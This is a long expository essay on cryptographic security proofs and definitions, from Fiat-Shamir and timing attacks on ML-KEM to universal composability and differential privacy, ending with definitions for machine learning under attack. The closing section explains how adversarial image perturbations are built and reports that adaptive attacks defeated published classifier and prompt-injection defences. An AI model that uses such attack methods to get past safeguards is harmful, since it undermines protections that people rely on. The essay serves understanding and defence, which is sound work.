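In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found an attack on a standard protocol with practical uses. The protocol lets one computer, the prover, convince others that it has carried out a long calculation correctly, so they don't have to repeat it. In the original version, a verifier sends random challenges, and a prover with a false result almost certainly fails one of them. A method that Amos Fiat and Shamir published in 1986 replaces the verifier with a hash function. The prover gets each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far. If the hash function were a random oracle,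 the prover couldn't prepare for the challenges. But an attacker who can choose the calculation can pick one that computes the actual hash function along the way, and so can work out its own challenge and produce a false result that passes.

The attack works whichever hash function the designers choose. Given any program and any output, the researchers can write another program that behaves identically, so testing would reveal nothing wrong, together with an accepted proof that it gave that output. The attack requires a calculation complex enough to contain the hash function, so designers can block the known attack by limiting the calculations they allow. But the proof in the random-oracle model doesn't establish whether that is enough to make the system secure.

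### A division that takes longer for some numbers

ML-KEM, the US standard for agreeing on secret keys in a way meant to resist quantum computers, has a proof of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks in the random-oracle model. To read each bit of a message, the receiver computes a number from 0 to 3328 and checks whether it is nearer to 0 or to half of 3329, counting in a circle where 0 follows 3328. The official reference code did this check by dividing by 3329.

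On some processors, dividing a larger number takes longer, and the code divided a number that depended on the secret key. In 2024 Daniel Bernstein and nine colleagues described how an attacker could send chosen ciphertexts, time the responses and work out the key. On a Raspberry Pi 2 and a common small chip, they recovered keys within hours from this division and within minutes from a similar one elsewhere in the code. Some compilers had already replaced the division with a multiplication that always takes the same time, so the same source code could be safe on one machine and unsafe on another.

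Timing of this kind is a side channel, a leak through a route that the security definition omits. Koblitz and Menezes classify side channels as a problem of inadequate definitions. Cryptographers have written definitions that give the adversary some leaked information, but these definitions have to limit what leaks, and a real device may leak more than the definition allows.

### A theorem too weak to use

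One common way to sign with RSA is to hash the message to a number below n and raise that number to the secret exponent. Bellare and Rogaway proved in the random-oracle model that a forger of these signatures could be used to undo RSA encryption. Their reduction places the number to be decrypted among the hash values that the forger sees. It succeeds only if the forger forges a signature on the message with that hash value, so a forger that hashes q messages yields a method that breaks RSA about once in q runs.

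Suppose that breaking RSA with a 2,048-bit n takes 2¹¹² steps, a common estimate. Suppose also that a forger always succeeds after hashing 2⁶⁰ messages, with one step for each. A thousand machines, each hashing a billion messages a second, could do that in about two weeks. The reduction would have to run this forger about 2⁶⁰ times, so it would break RSA in

2⁶⁰ × 2⁶⁰ = 2¹²⁰ steps

A security proof can turn a forger into an algorithm for solving the underlying hard problem, but that algorithm may be slower than the best known attack on the problem. Such a forger could then exist without contradicting the assumption that the problem is hard. The theorem is true, but it doesn't rule out a forger that would make the scheme useless.

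In 2000, Jean-Sébastien Coron improved the reduction so that the loss depends on the number of signatures the forger has seen instead of the number of messages it has hashed. With 2³⁰ signatures, about a billion, the total falls to 2⁹⁰. An attack on RSA at that total would be far better than any known, so the theorem now rules out this forger if the estimate is right.

Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang then reduced the loss to a factor of about two by having the signer hash one extra bit with each message. Few people believe this bit makes forgery a billion times harder, so the loss in the older proofs probably comes from the method of proof and not from a weakness in the scheme.

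Sometimes the loss is real, however. Suppose a million users each have an 80-bit key for a MAC, and an attacker sees each user's tag on the same message. He tries keys until one produces any of the million tags, which takes about 2⁶⁰ attempts instead of 2⁸⁰. The general proof that a MAC remains secure with many users loses a factor equal to the number of users, and this attack is faster by that full factor. An engineer can't tell from a loose theorem alone whether the loss is real.

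### AI attacks on hardness assumptions

None of these failures affected the underlying hard problem, but in 2026 AI systems began to make progress on such problems. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks, neither of which affected a system in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other is on a reduced version of AES.

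In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, such as "a or b or not c". Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power cn steps, for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster method that an internal Claude model discovered, with a computer-checked proof. OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of about n × log log n / √(log n). The saving grows slowly with n. Ignoring constant factors, the exponent is still three quarters of n when there are 2⁶⁴ variables.

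Theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that known algorithms were nearly the best possible. One example in Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, is that no algorithm could find k mutually connected points in a network much faster than trying every set of k. Such results no longer have proofs, though they may still be true. Fortnow also notes that the new algorithm is no faster at choosing weights that add up to a given total, the problem behind Merkle and Hellman's knapsack cipher.

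Most proofs for ordinary encryption don't rely on the exponential time hypothesis, which is about the hardest cases of 3-SAT. They assume that no efficient algorithm solves randomly chosen cases of one particular problem, such as factoring. The problem doesn't have to take exponential time to solve. Factoring algorithms much faster than that have been known for decades, and RSA users choose keys long enough to compensate.

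The attacks on lattice problems that Anthropic published on November 30 bear directly on encryption. ML-KEM relies on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors, a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Suppose the secret numbers are x = 3 and y = 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 17. The public equations might be 2x + 4y ≈ 10 and 7x + y ≈ 8, where both left sides are exactly 9. Without the errors, school algebra recovers x and y. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors grow as the equations are combined and soon hide the answer.

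In plain LWE, 256 equations in 256 unknowns need 65,536 random coefficients. Ring-LWE chooses one row of 256 at random and gets the others by shifting it and changing the sign of whatever wraps around. Module-LWE, which ML-KEM uses, arranges several such blocks in a grid. The pattern makes keys smaller, but an attacker might be able to exploit it.

Anthropic's new quantum algorithm exploits the structure of structured lattices. For a fixed number of blocks of size n, it runs in time of about n to the power log n, where people had expected close to exponential time. Extremely large structured lattices are therefore easier to break than unstructured ones of similar size, as Ryan explained in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026).

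This attack doesn't break the standards. For n = 256, n to the power log n is only 2⁶⁴, but that leaves out the constants. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. Stronger versions add more blocks and keep n at 256, so a result about growing n has little bearing on them. The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but can't yet tell whether this will make the standards easier to break. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

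Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, accepted that there was no imminent danger but concluded that nobody can still consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers. He recalled asking in 2022 why the standards didn't use unstructured lattices and accept larger keys, and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him. The results support using unstructured lattices, since Anthropic found no better attack on them and some of its other findings strengthen the case for them.

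Ring-LWE also had a security proof. A 2012 paper claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for it, based on a reduction from problems on ideal lattices, a special class of lattices. In June, five months before Anthropic's results, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that attacks had weakened ideal lattices so much that no expert would now rely on them. If so, the reduction was still valid but no longer gave a reason to trust Ring-LWE.

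The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also gave attackers a new tool. Smart's *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from him, rewrites some forms of Ring-LWE as a network of logical conditions, then applies a theorem from the work on the refutation. The resulting attack runs on an ordinary computer in slightly less than exponential time, but the note claims no practical use for it.

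The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 affect cryptography already in use and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said the weaknesses "have always existed", so the proofs that assumed otherwise never protected anyone from an attacker who knew about them. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer standards.

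In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) uses the NSA's advice to infer that the weak systems are probably 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used to agree on keys and sign messages. The companies have not confirmed this. Until they name the algorithms, outsiders can't tell which proofs rely on assumptions that no longer hold.

### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

Neal Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began criticizing security proofs in 2004. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that proving theorems often has limited relevance to cryptography and frequently produces confusing and misleading papers. Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that these claims were "utterly wrong" and rested on philosophical flaws and misconceptions about the research.

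Koblitz and Menezes disagreed with Goldreich most about intuition. They said that an informal but convincing argument was sometimes enough to reject what a proof seemed to imply. Katz and Wang's extra bit is a good example, since common sense is probably a better guide there than the size of the loss in the proof. Goldreich thought they were rejecting rigorous analysis itself and making a fetish of intuition. The history of ciphers before 1982 supports him, because cryptographers had relied on intuition to trust the knapsack cipher and the first protocol for mental poker, and both turned out to be insecure.

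Koblitz and Menezes also disagreed with Goldreich about random oracles. They thought the 1998 counterexample was too contrived to shake their confidence in the model. Goldreich, who had helped to construct it, came to think the model had done more harm than good because people mistook an idealized check for a real guarantee. The 2025 attack supports Goldreich's view, though an attack on one protocol doesn't discredit the many others whose proofs use random oracles.

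The critique's publication also caused a dispute. The *Journal of Cryptology* printed it with an *Editor's Note* (2007) that called it a position paper without theorems and acknowledged the controversy. Goldreich later wrote that he had objected to its publication because it was not a new technical contribution, not because he disagreed with it.

Koblitz and Menezes are right that the phrase "provable security" suggests more than the proofs establish. An administrator who read in 2002 that a version of SSH was provably secure would not have guessed that a receiver waiting for data could leak plaintext. But their examples don't show that designers would do better without proofs. Albrecht and his colleagues could identify exactly what the SSH proof had left out because it included an explicit statement of what it covered.

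### What survives when a premise fails

If a security proof is correct, an attacker can succeed only by solving the hard problem, exploiting something the model leaves out or idealizes, or staying within the advantage the theorem allows. A proof also helps designers after a scheme is broken. Once Inoue and Minematsu had found the fault in OCB2, cryptographers could check that the earlier and later versions of OCB did not share it. When Shamir broke the basic knapsack cipher, its designers had no comparable way to tell which variants were safe.

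In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to look for faults in published schemes and found eight that fail. One was a digital version of a sealed envelope, meant to fix its contents in advance, but its owner could open it to show any message. They report that every failure "sits one level above the assumption it rests on", meaning that the construction was wrong but the hard problem remained unbroken. This is partly because they listed faulty assumptions separately. Still, the pattern suggests that how a scheme uses a hard problem is at least as much of a risk as the problem itself.

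The match between the model and the real system is the hardest condition to check. A computer can verify an argument, and mathematicians can study an assumption for decades, but nobody can list every way a running system might differ from its model. Semantic security removed the need to list the facts a ciphertext might leak, but the list of things a security definition doesn't mention is still open-ended.

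CIRG recommends combining two schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both, and building systems that can replace either one quickly. This is sensible protection against a failed assumption, but both schemes run on the same computer and inside the same protocol, so combining them wouldn't have stopped Terrapin.

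## How general a security definition can be

Cryptographers have separate definitions of security for encryption, signatures, key agreement and dozens of other tasks, and never found a single definition for all of them. Each definition covers every efficient attacker, whatever its strategy, but only for one goal. The definitions share the format of the security game.

| Goal | What the adversary can do | What counts as success |
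|---|---|---|
| Stretching a short random string into a long one | See as many of the long strings as it likes | Telling them from truly random strings |
| Encryption | Encrypt messages and have other ciphertexts decrypted | Telling which of two messages a ciphertext contains |
| Signatures | Get signatures on messages it chooses | Signing a new message |
| Key agreement | Control all the traffic, learn some keys and take over some users | Telling the key of an untouched conversation from a random string |

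The last of these took several attempts to write down. If an adversary can take over users and learn keys, it can always win by taking over one of the two people in the target conversation. The definition therefore has to specify which conversations still count, which requires specifying who is talking to whom. Rogaway recalls that he and Bellare tried one way of doing this in 1993, switched in 1995 to another that he regretted almost immediately, and later adopted a third. Rackoff also found that the 1995 definition was too weak for some uses, because it made the adversary stop as soon as it had seen the key it was meant to identify. In Rogaway's experience, first attempts at complicated definitions usually contain poor choices or bugs.

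### Canetti's ideal service

Definitions also grew because most of them covered only a protocol running alone. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, lists encryption, key exchange and several other tasks whose first definitions proved too weak when other protocols ran at the same time. One of these tasks is commitment, in which a person fixes a value, keeps it hidden, and reveals it later.

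Canetti and Fischlin point out in *Universally Composable Commitments* that two protocols can each be non-malleable when run alone and still fail when run together. Suppose bidders in two auctions commit to their bids by encrypting them under the same published key, and nobody holds the matching secret key. The encryption is non-malleable, but the first auction encrypts the bid itself and the second encrypts the bid minus one. A rival copies a ciphertext of 7 from the first auction into the second, where it counts as a bid of 8. When the first bidder opens her commitment, he uses the same information to open his.

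Canetti proposed one framework for stating any security goal, instead of adding each new danger to each definition. He first published it in *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (Canetti, 2000). The framework begins with an ideal service, an imaginary third party that nobody can corrupt. For commitment, the committer privately gives the service a value. The service tells the receiver only that a value has arrived, and reveals the value when the committer asks.

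A real protocol has no such third party, only messages. To compare the two, Canetti adds an environment, an algorithm that represents everything else going on, including the users, other protocols and the people attacking them. The environment chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can exchange information with the adversary at any moment. The protocol is secure if, for every adversary A that attacks it, there is a simulator S that attacks only the ideal service, such that no efficient environment can tell which situation it is in. In other words, this difference is negligible:

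Difference = | Pr[it answers "real" with the protocol and A] − Pr[it answers "real" with the service and S] |

The simulator has to imitate everything the adversary would have shown the environment, using only what the ideal service provides. If the protocol's messages revealed the committed value early, no simulator could imitate them, because the ideal service doesn't release the value until the commitment is opened. So if the simulator succeeds, an adversary can do no more damage to the real protocol than to the ideal service, which the designer has specified to allow almost none.

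This definition makes it safe to build large protocols from small ones. A designer can write an auction as if the ideal service existed, prove the auction secure, and then replace each use of the service with a real commitment protocol. Canetti's composition theorem guarantees that no environment can detect the change. For any one commitment, the rest of the auction and everything around it count as an environment. If the replacement had a detectable effect, that environment could distinguish the protocol from the service, which the definition rules out. With many commitments, the proof replaces them one at a time, as in the hybrid argument.

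The guarantee holds when the protocol runs alongside any other protocol, including one not yet written. But the basic theorem requires that the protocol share no internal parts, such as a key, with the protocols around it. The two auctions above share a key, so they need an extended version of the theorem, which Canetti also describes in *Treading the Impossible*.

### Why commitment needs trusted setup

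Canetti and Fischlin proved that two people cannot achieve this kind of commitment by exchanging messages alone. Their proof assumes, for contradiction, that they can. The environment picks a random bit and writes all the committer's messages itself, following the honest procedure for committing to that bit. A dishonest committer just forwards them.

In the ideal version, the simulator must work out the committed bit from the messages and give it to the service at the moment of commitment. Otherwise the service will later reveal the wrong bit about half the time, and the environment can distinguish the ideal version from the real protocol. But a dishonest receiver could run the same simulator on an honest committer's messages and learn her bit before she opens the commitment. A protocol that satisfied the definition would therefore fail to hide the committed bit.

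Earlier security proofs avoided this contradiction by letting the simulator rewind the other party, running it again from an earlier point with different questions. A real receiver can't do that to a real committer. Canetti's simulator can't do it either, because it would have to rewind the environment, which represents the rest of the world.

The same obstacle affects zero-knowledge proofs and fair coin-tossing between two people who don't trust each other. It disappears if more people take part and most of them are honest. Two people can also avoid it by using a common reference string, which someone trustworthy picks at random and publishes. In the ideal version, the simulator creates this string and can generate it together with a secret that lets the simulator read commitments. In one of Canetti and Fischlin's protocols, the string includes a public key for encryption that resists adaptive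 chosen-ciphertext attacks, and the secret is the decryption key.

In practice, somebody has to generate the string, and anyone who keeps the decryption key can read every commitment. Other researchers have looked for definitions that need less trust. *Adaptive Hardness and Composable Security in the Plain Model from Standard Assumptions* gives a different security definition that still holds under composition and assumes only that the parties can authenticate each other's messages.

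### Rogaway's doubts about a general framework

In 2004 Rogaway thought general frameworks like Canetti's were probably the most important work on definitions then under way, but he had several doubts. Their definitions were long and complex, and he thought definitions had to be clear and succinct to be useful. (The 2018 revision of Canetti's paper is about a hundred pages long.) The general definitions also seemed less intuitive than those written directly for one goal. People assumed the general ones were always stronger, but had not always proved it.

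Simulators also bothered him. They make obvious sense for zero-knowledge proofs, which are meant to ensure that the verifier could have produced the conversation without help, but he thought they played a more technical role in commitment or key agreement. The impossibility theorem gives this complaint some support, because it depends on what a simulator must be able to do, and ordinary definitions of commitment don't require a simulator to read the committed value from the messages.

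His last doubt was whether an ideal service could express everything that matters about a task. In an election, for example, voters shouldn't be able to prove how they voted, because if they could, someone could buy or coerce their votes. A designer who describes a service that collects votes and announces the total may never think of this requirement.

So even in Canetti's framework, somebody has to decide what each service should do. The framework gives cryptographers a common language for stating goals and a rule for combining guarantees, but each service still has its own goal. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a set of separate threat models with a composition theorem, which would fall short of a unified theory of agency.

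### Programs that hide their own code

Sometimes the natural ideal is impossible to achieve. Program obfuscation is meant to scramble a program so that people can run it but can't understand it. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman suggested that scrambling the program for a secret-key cipher might produce a public key. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) gives the example of someone on vacation who wants a colleague to read only the encrypted emails about one urgent project. The colleague would get a scrambled program that contains the decryption key but displays only those emails.

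The obvious definition of secure obfuscation follows semantic security. An obfuscator creates a virtual black box if anything someone can efficiently compute from the scrambled code, they could also compute by running the program on chosen inputs and looking at the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, a revision of a 2001 paper) that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

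A simplified version of their counterexample is a program that contains two random 128-bit numbers, a question and an answer, and does two things:

1. Given a number, it returns the answer if the number is the question, and 0 otherwise.
2. Given another program, it runs that program on the question. If the result is the answer, it prints its own original source code.

Someone who can only send inputs will almost certainly never guess the question or write a program that answers it correctly. But someone who has the code, however scrambled, can feed it to itself. The copy answers correctly, so the program prints its source. Scrambling can't prevent this, because the scrambled program has to behave exactly like the original.

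Barak and colleagues concluded that the virtual black box was "inherently flawed" as a goal for general obfuscators, and suggested weaker definitions. One of them, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires only that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart.

This looked like the worst of both worlds, as Barak puts it. It seemed very hard to build, because if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as Goldbach conjectured, then a program that checks this for any given even number must look the same after scrambling as a program that always answers "yes". It also seemed useless, because showing that scrambling hides the key in the vacation program seems to require a program that does the same job without revealing the key, and anyone who had that program could simply use it.

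In 2013 Sanjam Garg and five coauthors proposed a way to build such an obfuscator and showed that it was useful after all. For selective decryption, they used Naor and Yung's trick of encrypting each message under two keys. Both ciphertexts provably contain the same message, so a program that decrypts with the first key gives the same outputs as one that decrypts with the second. Once obfuscated, the two programs look alike. The colleague's program therefore can't help her attack encryption under the first key, because she couldn't tell it from a program that doesn't contain that key. The same argument protects the second key.

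With the weaker definition, researchers went on to recover many, but not all, of the other uses they had wanted from the virtual black box. These results were theoretical and still far from practical in 2016, when the only implementation Barak knew of turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into an obfuscated version that took up 31 gigabytes.

### From anonymized tables to differential privacy

Statisticians faced a similar problem when publishing data. A hospital may want to release facts about its patients as a group without revealing anything about a particular patient. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that access to the data should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. This is semantic security with the published data in place of the ciphertext.

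In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, who had earlier helped to define non-malleability, showed that useful data can't meet this standard because of what an attacker may already know. In her example, the attacker knows that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once a survey publishes that average, he can work out her height, even if she took no part in the survey. Encryption avoids this problem because only the intended reader has the key, whereas published statistics are supposed to inform everyone, including the attacker.

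Dwork and her colleagues replaced Dalenius's goal with differential privacy, which asks how much difference one person's data makes. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except for one person's record, and let M be the procedure, which involves some randomness, that produces the published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

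Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1, and the published result would have been almost as likely whatever that person's record contained. The height example doesn't count as a violation, because the average would have been about the same without her. This guarantee is weaker than the one Dalenius wanted. A study showing that smoking causes cancer may still lead an insurer to charge a smoker more, but the study would have had that effect whether or not he took part.

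Randomized response, an interview method that Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, can satisfy this definition. Suppose researchers ask 10,000 people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she tells the truth. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has evaded tax therefore has a 75% chance of saying "yes", and someone who hasn't has a 25% chance. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one group as from the other, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

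An observer who thought there was a 30% chance that a particular person had evaded tax would raise this to about 56% on hearing "yes", and lower it to 12.5% on hearing "no". The person can always say that the coin made her answer that way. The researchers can still estimate how many people have evaded tax. If 3,000 of the 10,000 people have, about 2,250 of them will say "yes", along with about 1,750 of the other 7,000, which makes about 4,000 in total. Subtracting 2,500, a quarter of the 10,000, and doubling the result gives an estimate of 3,000, with a typical error of about 87.

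Differential privacy also has a simple composition rule, which is that the factors from repeated questions multiply. If the researchers ask the same person again and she tosses new coins, the factor of 3 becomes 9. After ten rounds it is about 59,000, and her true answer is almost certain. The protection weakens with each round at a rate known in advance.

Earlier anonymization rules had no such guarantee, and they were repeatedly broken and patched, much as ciphers were before 1982. Data holders first removed names. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by matching a birth date, sex and postcode with the voter roll. She and Pierangela Samarati proposed k-anonymity, which blurs such details until each record matches at least k − 1 others. Other researchers objected that everyone in a matching group might have the same disease,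 so a new rule required several different diseases in each group. Those diseases could still be similar enough to reveal something, as when all of them affect the stomach, so another rule required the mix of diseases in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table.

These rules didn't combine safely either. Suppose a woman visits two hospitals. One publishes a table that places her in a group whose members have flu or cancer, and the other places her in a group with cancer or diabetes. Each table alone leaves two possibilities, but together they show that she has cancer.

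These rules specified what a published table should look like and made assumptions about what the attacker knew. Differential privacy instead limits what the publishing procedure can do, so no new source of outside information can invalidate a correct proof. But it doesn't determine how small ε should be. For the records of individuals in its 2020 redistricting data, the US Census Bureau chose 17.14, and e to that power is about 28 million. At that setting, the theorem alone guarantees very little, though the actual protection may be much better than this worst case.

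### Did cryptographers discover their definitions?

Rogaway distinguishes two views of how a field gets its concepts. On the realist view, physicists arrived at quarks because quarks exist, and physicists on another planet would arrive at them too. On the constructionist view, a concept depends on the history and tastes of the people who made it and could have turned out differently. He considers Goldreich a realist about cryptography. AI researchers who look for the "true name" of a concept similarly hope to discover a definition that survives a determined search for loopholes.

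Rogaway (2019) takes the opposite view in *An Obsession with Definitions*, writing that in his own work he has the overwhelming sense that he is "constructing a definition, not discovering it". His main example is secret-key encryption. In the 1990s, he thought the only reasonable way to define it was as a randomized procedure. He now prefers to define it as a deterministic procedure that takes a nonce from the user. He concludes that the belief that secure encryption must be random is "pure construction".

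Under either definition, encrypting the same message twice must still give different ciphertexts. Cryptographers could choose only whether the variation comes from randomness or a counter.

Hash functions are a better example for Rogaway. People wanted to call a hash function good if no efficient algorithm can find two inputs with the same output. But if the outputs are 160 bits long, there are twice as many 161-bit inputs as outputs, so such pairs must exist, and so must a very short program that prints one of them. Nobody may know how to write that program, but its existence is enough to make every such function fail the definition. Theorists therefore insisted on defining families of hash functions, with a key to select one, although the functions people actually used had no key. As a student, Rogaway thought the need for families was beyond dispute. In 2006 he showed that they are unnecessary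 if theorems give an explicit method for turning an attack on a protocol into a pair of colliding inputs. The requirement had come from the way theorists were used to stating their theorems.

The best evidence that secrecy has a single true definition to be discovered is the proof that semantic security, indistinguishability and Yao's compression test are equivalent. But this agreement is partly special to encryption. Semantic security compares an attacker who has the output with one who doesn't, while indistinguishability compares two outputs with each other. For obfuscation and data privacy, the first kind of comparison gives a standard that nobody can meet, while the second gives an achievable one. If secrecy had a single true definition, one would expect the two approaches to agree more often.

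A reasonable compromise is that people choose the question and then discover much about the answer. Nobody had to ask for commitments that remain secure alongside every other protocol, but once Canetti had asked, it was a fact that two people couldn't achieve them without help. Rogaway accepts that cryptographers feel like seekers of truth while proving a theorem, or even writing a definition, but he thinks the feeling is probably wrong.

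If definitions are constructed, they need a test other than truth. Rogaway proposes judging them in retrospect, by how many people use them and whether those people find interesting things to say. He defends the standard definition of a block cipher this way. The definition gives the adversary more power than any real attacker has, but ciphers such as AES seem to meet it, and it leads to simple proofs about schemes built from those ciphers.

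How useful a theoretical idea seems in practice can depend on when it is judged. In 2012 Rogaway wrote that zero-knowledge proofs, in their traditional form, had inspired thousands of papers but had little effect on practice. Four years later the digital currency Zcash began using a descendant of them to hide payments.

A definition's popularity can also mislead, as one of Rogaway's examples shows. A 2012 definition described encryption that can start sending ciphertext before it has read the whole message and supposedly stays safe if the user repeats a nonce. By 2014, a dozen entries in an international design competition claimed to meet it, an influence Rogaway calls extraordinary. In 2015, he and three colleagues argued that the definition made little sense. When nonces repeat, an attacker who can add text before a secret can arrange for a block to contain only one unknown byte, then find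 that byte in at most 256 tries. All of the dozen designs could have met the definition and still allowed this attack.

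## Security definitions for machine learning under outside attack

Cryptography's methods carry over to AI most directly when an outsider attacks a model by controlling its input, because the attacker then has limited access, much like the adversary in a security game. Researchers have been writing definitions for this situation for more than a decade, first for image classifiers and more recently for language models that act on a user's behalf.

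### Adversarial examples and adaptive attacks

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "stop sign", to each picture. By 2013 researchers had found they could make accurate classifiers fail by changing an image in ways people can hardly see. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), such changes could often make a classifier do no better than random guessing, even if it normally outperformed people.

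Let f be a classifier and x an image that it labels correctly. Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, define an adversarial example as an altered image x + δ for which

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size the attacker may use. Size can be measured as the largest change to any one pixel, the number of pixels changed, or the overall length of δ, and this choice is part of the threat model. The images within the limit form a "ball" around x, and the classifier is robust at x if the ball contains no adversarial example.

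A very simple classifier shows how tiny changes to an image add up. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is positive. A common limit on attacks is a change of 8/255, or about 0.03, per pixel. An attacker who darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every other pixel by that amount lowers the total by about 3.1. If a stop sign's total was 2, it is now about −1.1, and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

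Researchers published many defences, and others broke them with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs knowing how the defence works. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) recounts that in 2017 Carlini and Wagner studied ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and got past all ten. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) reports the same pattern with language models, where adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks.

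### Certified robustness

The simple classifier also suggests a way out of this cycle, which is to prove that no attack within the limit can succeed on a given image. If an image's total is 4, no permitted change can make the total negative, because none can lower it by more than about 3.1.

Neural networks are too complicated for such a direct calculation, but in 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found a way around this called randomized smoothing. It adds random noise to the image many times, has the network label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely affects the range of noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote by much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies, more than half, get the winning label, then no change shorter than

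σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off a share p of a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the guaranteed distance is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. (In practice p is an estimate from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.)

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute certified defences like this one to the problem's explicit bounds on the attacker. But they consider robustness within a small ball a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

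### Stickers on stop signs

A distance of 0.64 is less than the change made by turning a single pixel from black to white, which has length 1. A sticker on a stop sign changes thousands of pixels, so the altered sign is far outside the ball, but any driver would still recognize it. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study of spammers who hide explicit images from automatic detectors. The spammers used crude alterations, such as laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture, and had no reason to keep the change small.

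Removing the limit altogether doesn't work either, because an attacker could then repaint the stop sign as a yield sign, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. The definition should cover every picture that still shows the same object, but Gluch and colleagues point out that people's notion of "the same object" is hard to define formally.

Cryptographers usually assume an adversary stronger than real attackers, so that their proofs also cover weaker ones. A proof about the small ball assumes the attacker can make only small changes to an input, so it doesn't cover most of the attacks people actually carry out.

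### Letting the classifier decline to answer

Shafi Goldwasser, who had helped define semantic security, and her three coauthors avoided this problem in 2020 by changing the goal. In their definition, the attacker can submit any input, and the classifier can decline to answer. The classifier must rarely give a wrong answer on the attacker's inputs and rarely decline ordinary inputs.

Let P be the distribution of ordinary inputs and Q any distribution the attacker likes. The correct labels follow some unknown rule f from a known class of rules. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. It produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to label. Its performance depends on two numbers:

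Errors = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x) and x is in S], with x drawn from Q

Rejections = Pr[x is not in S], with x drawn from P

The learner has to keep the sum of the two below a chosen level with high probability, whatever P, Q and f are. Only rejections of ordinary inputs count, because the classifier should reject all of the attacker's inputs if they look nothing like the training examples.

Goldwasser and colleagues met this definition with an algorithm called Rejectron. Suppose a number is "safe" if it lies in a certain interval. In the training examples, numbers from 40 to 60 were safe and numbers below 20 or above 80 were not, and there were no examples in between. The learner settles on the interval from 40 to 60, and an attacker submits the number 70 a thousand times. Rejectron looks for a rival interval that fits all the training examples but disagrees with the learner's on many of the submitted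 inputs. The interval from 40 to 75 is one, so Rejectron rejects every number on which the two intervals disagree. It repeats this until it finds no more rivals.

The proof is short. If the classifier were still wrong about many of the inputs it had accepted, the true rule would itself be a rival, and the search would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it rejects few ordinary inputs, which come from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the errors are at most 2ε* and the rejections at most ε*, where

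ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

The number d, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2. With a million examples and δ = 1%, the theorem limits errors to about 3.1% and rejections to about 1.5%. A similar theorem covers an attacker who sees the trained classifier before choosing the inputs.

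Under this definition, each input has a correct label and the classifier makes a mistake if it gives a different one, so the definition does not need to say what counts as the same object. The correct label for a stop sign with a sticker on it is still "stop sign", but if someone repaints it as a yield sign, the correct label becomes "yield sign". Similarly, computer scientists replaced the virtual black box definition of obfuscation with a weaker one that they could achieve.

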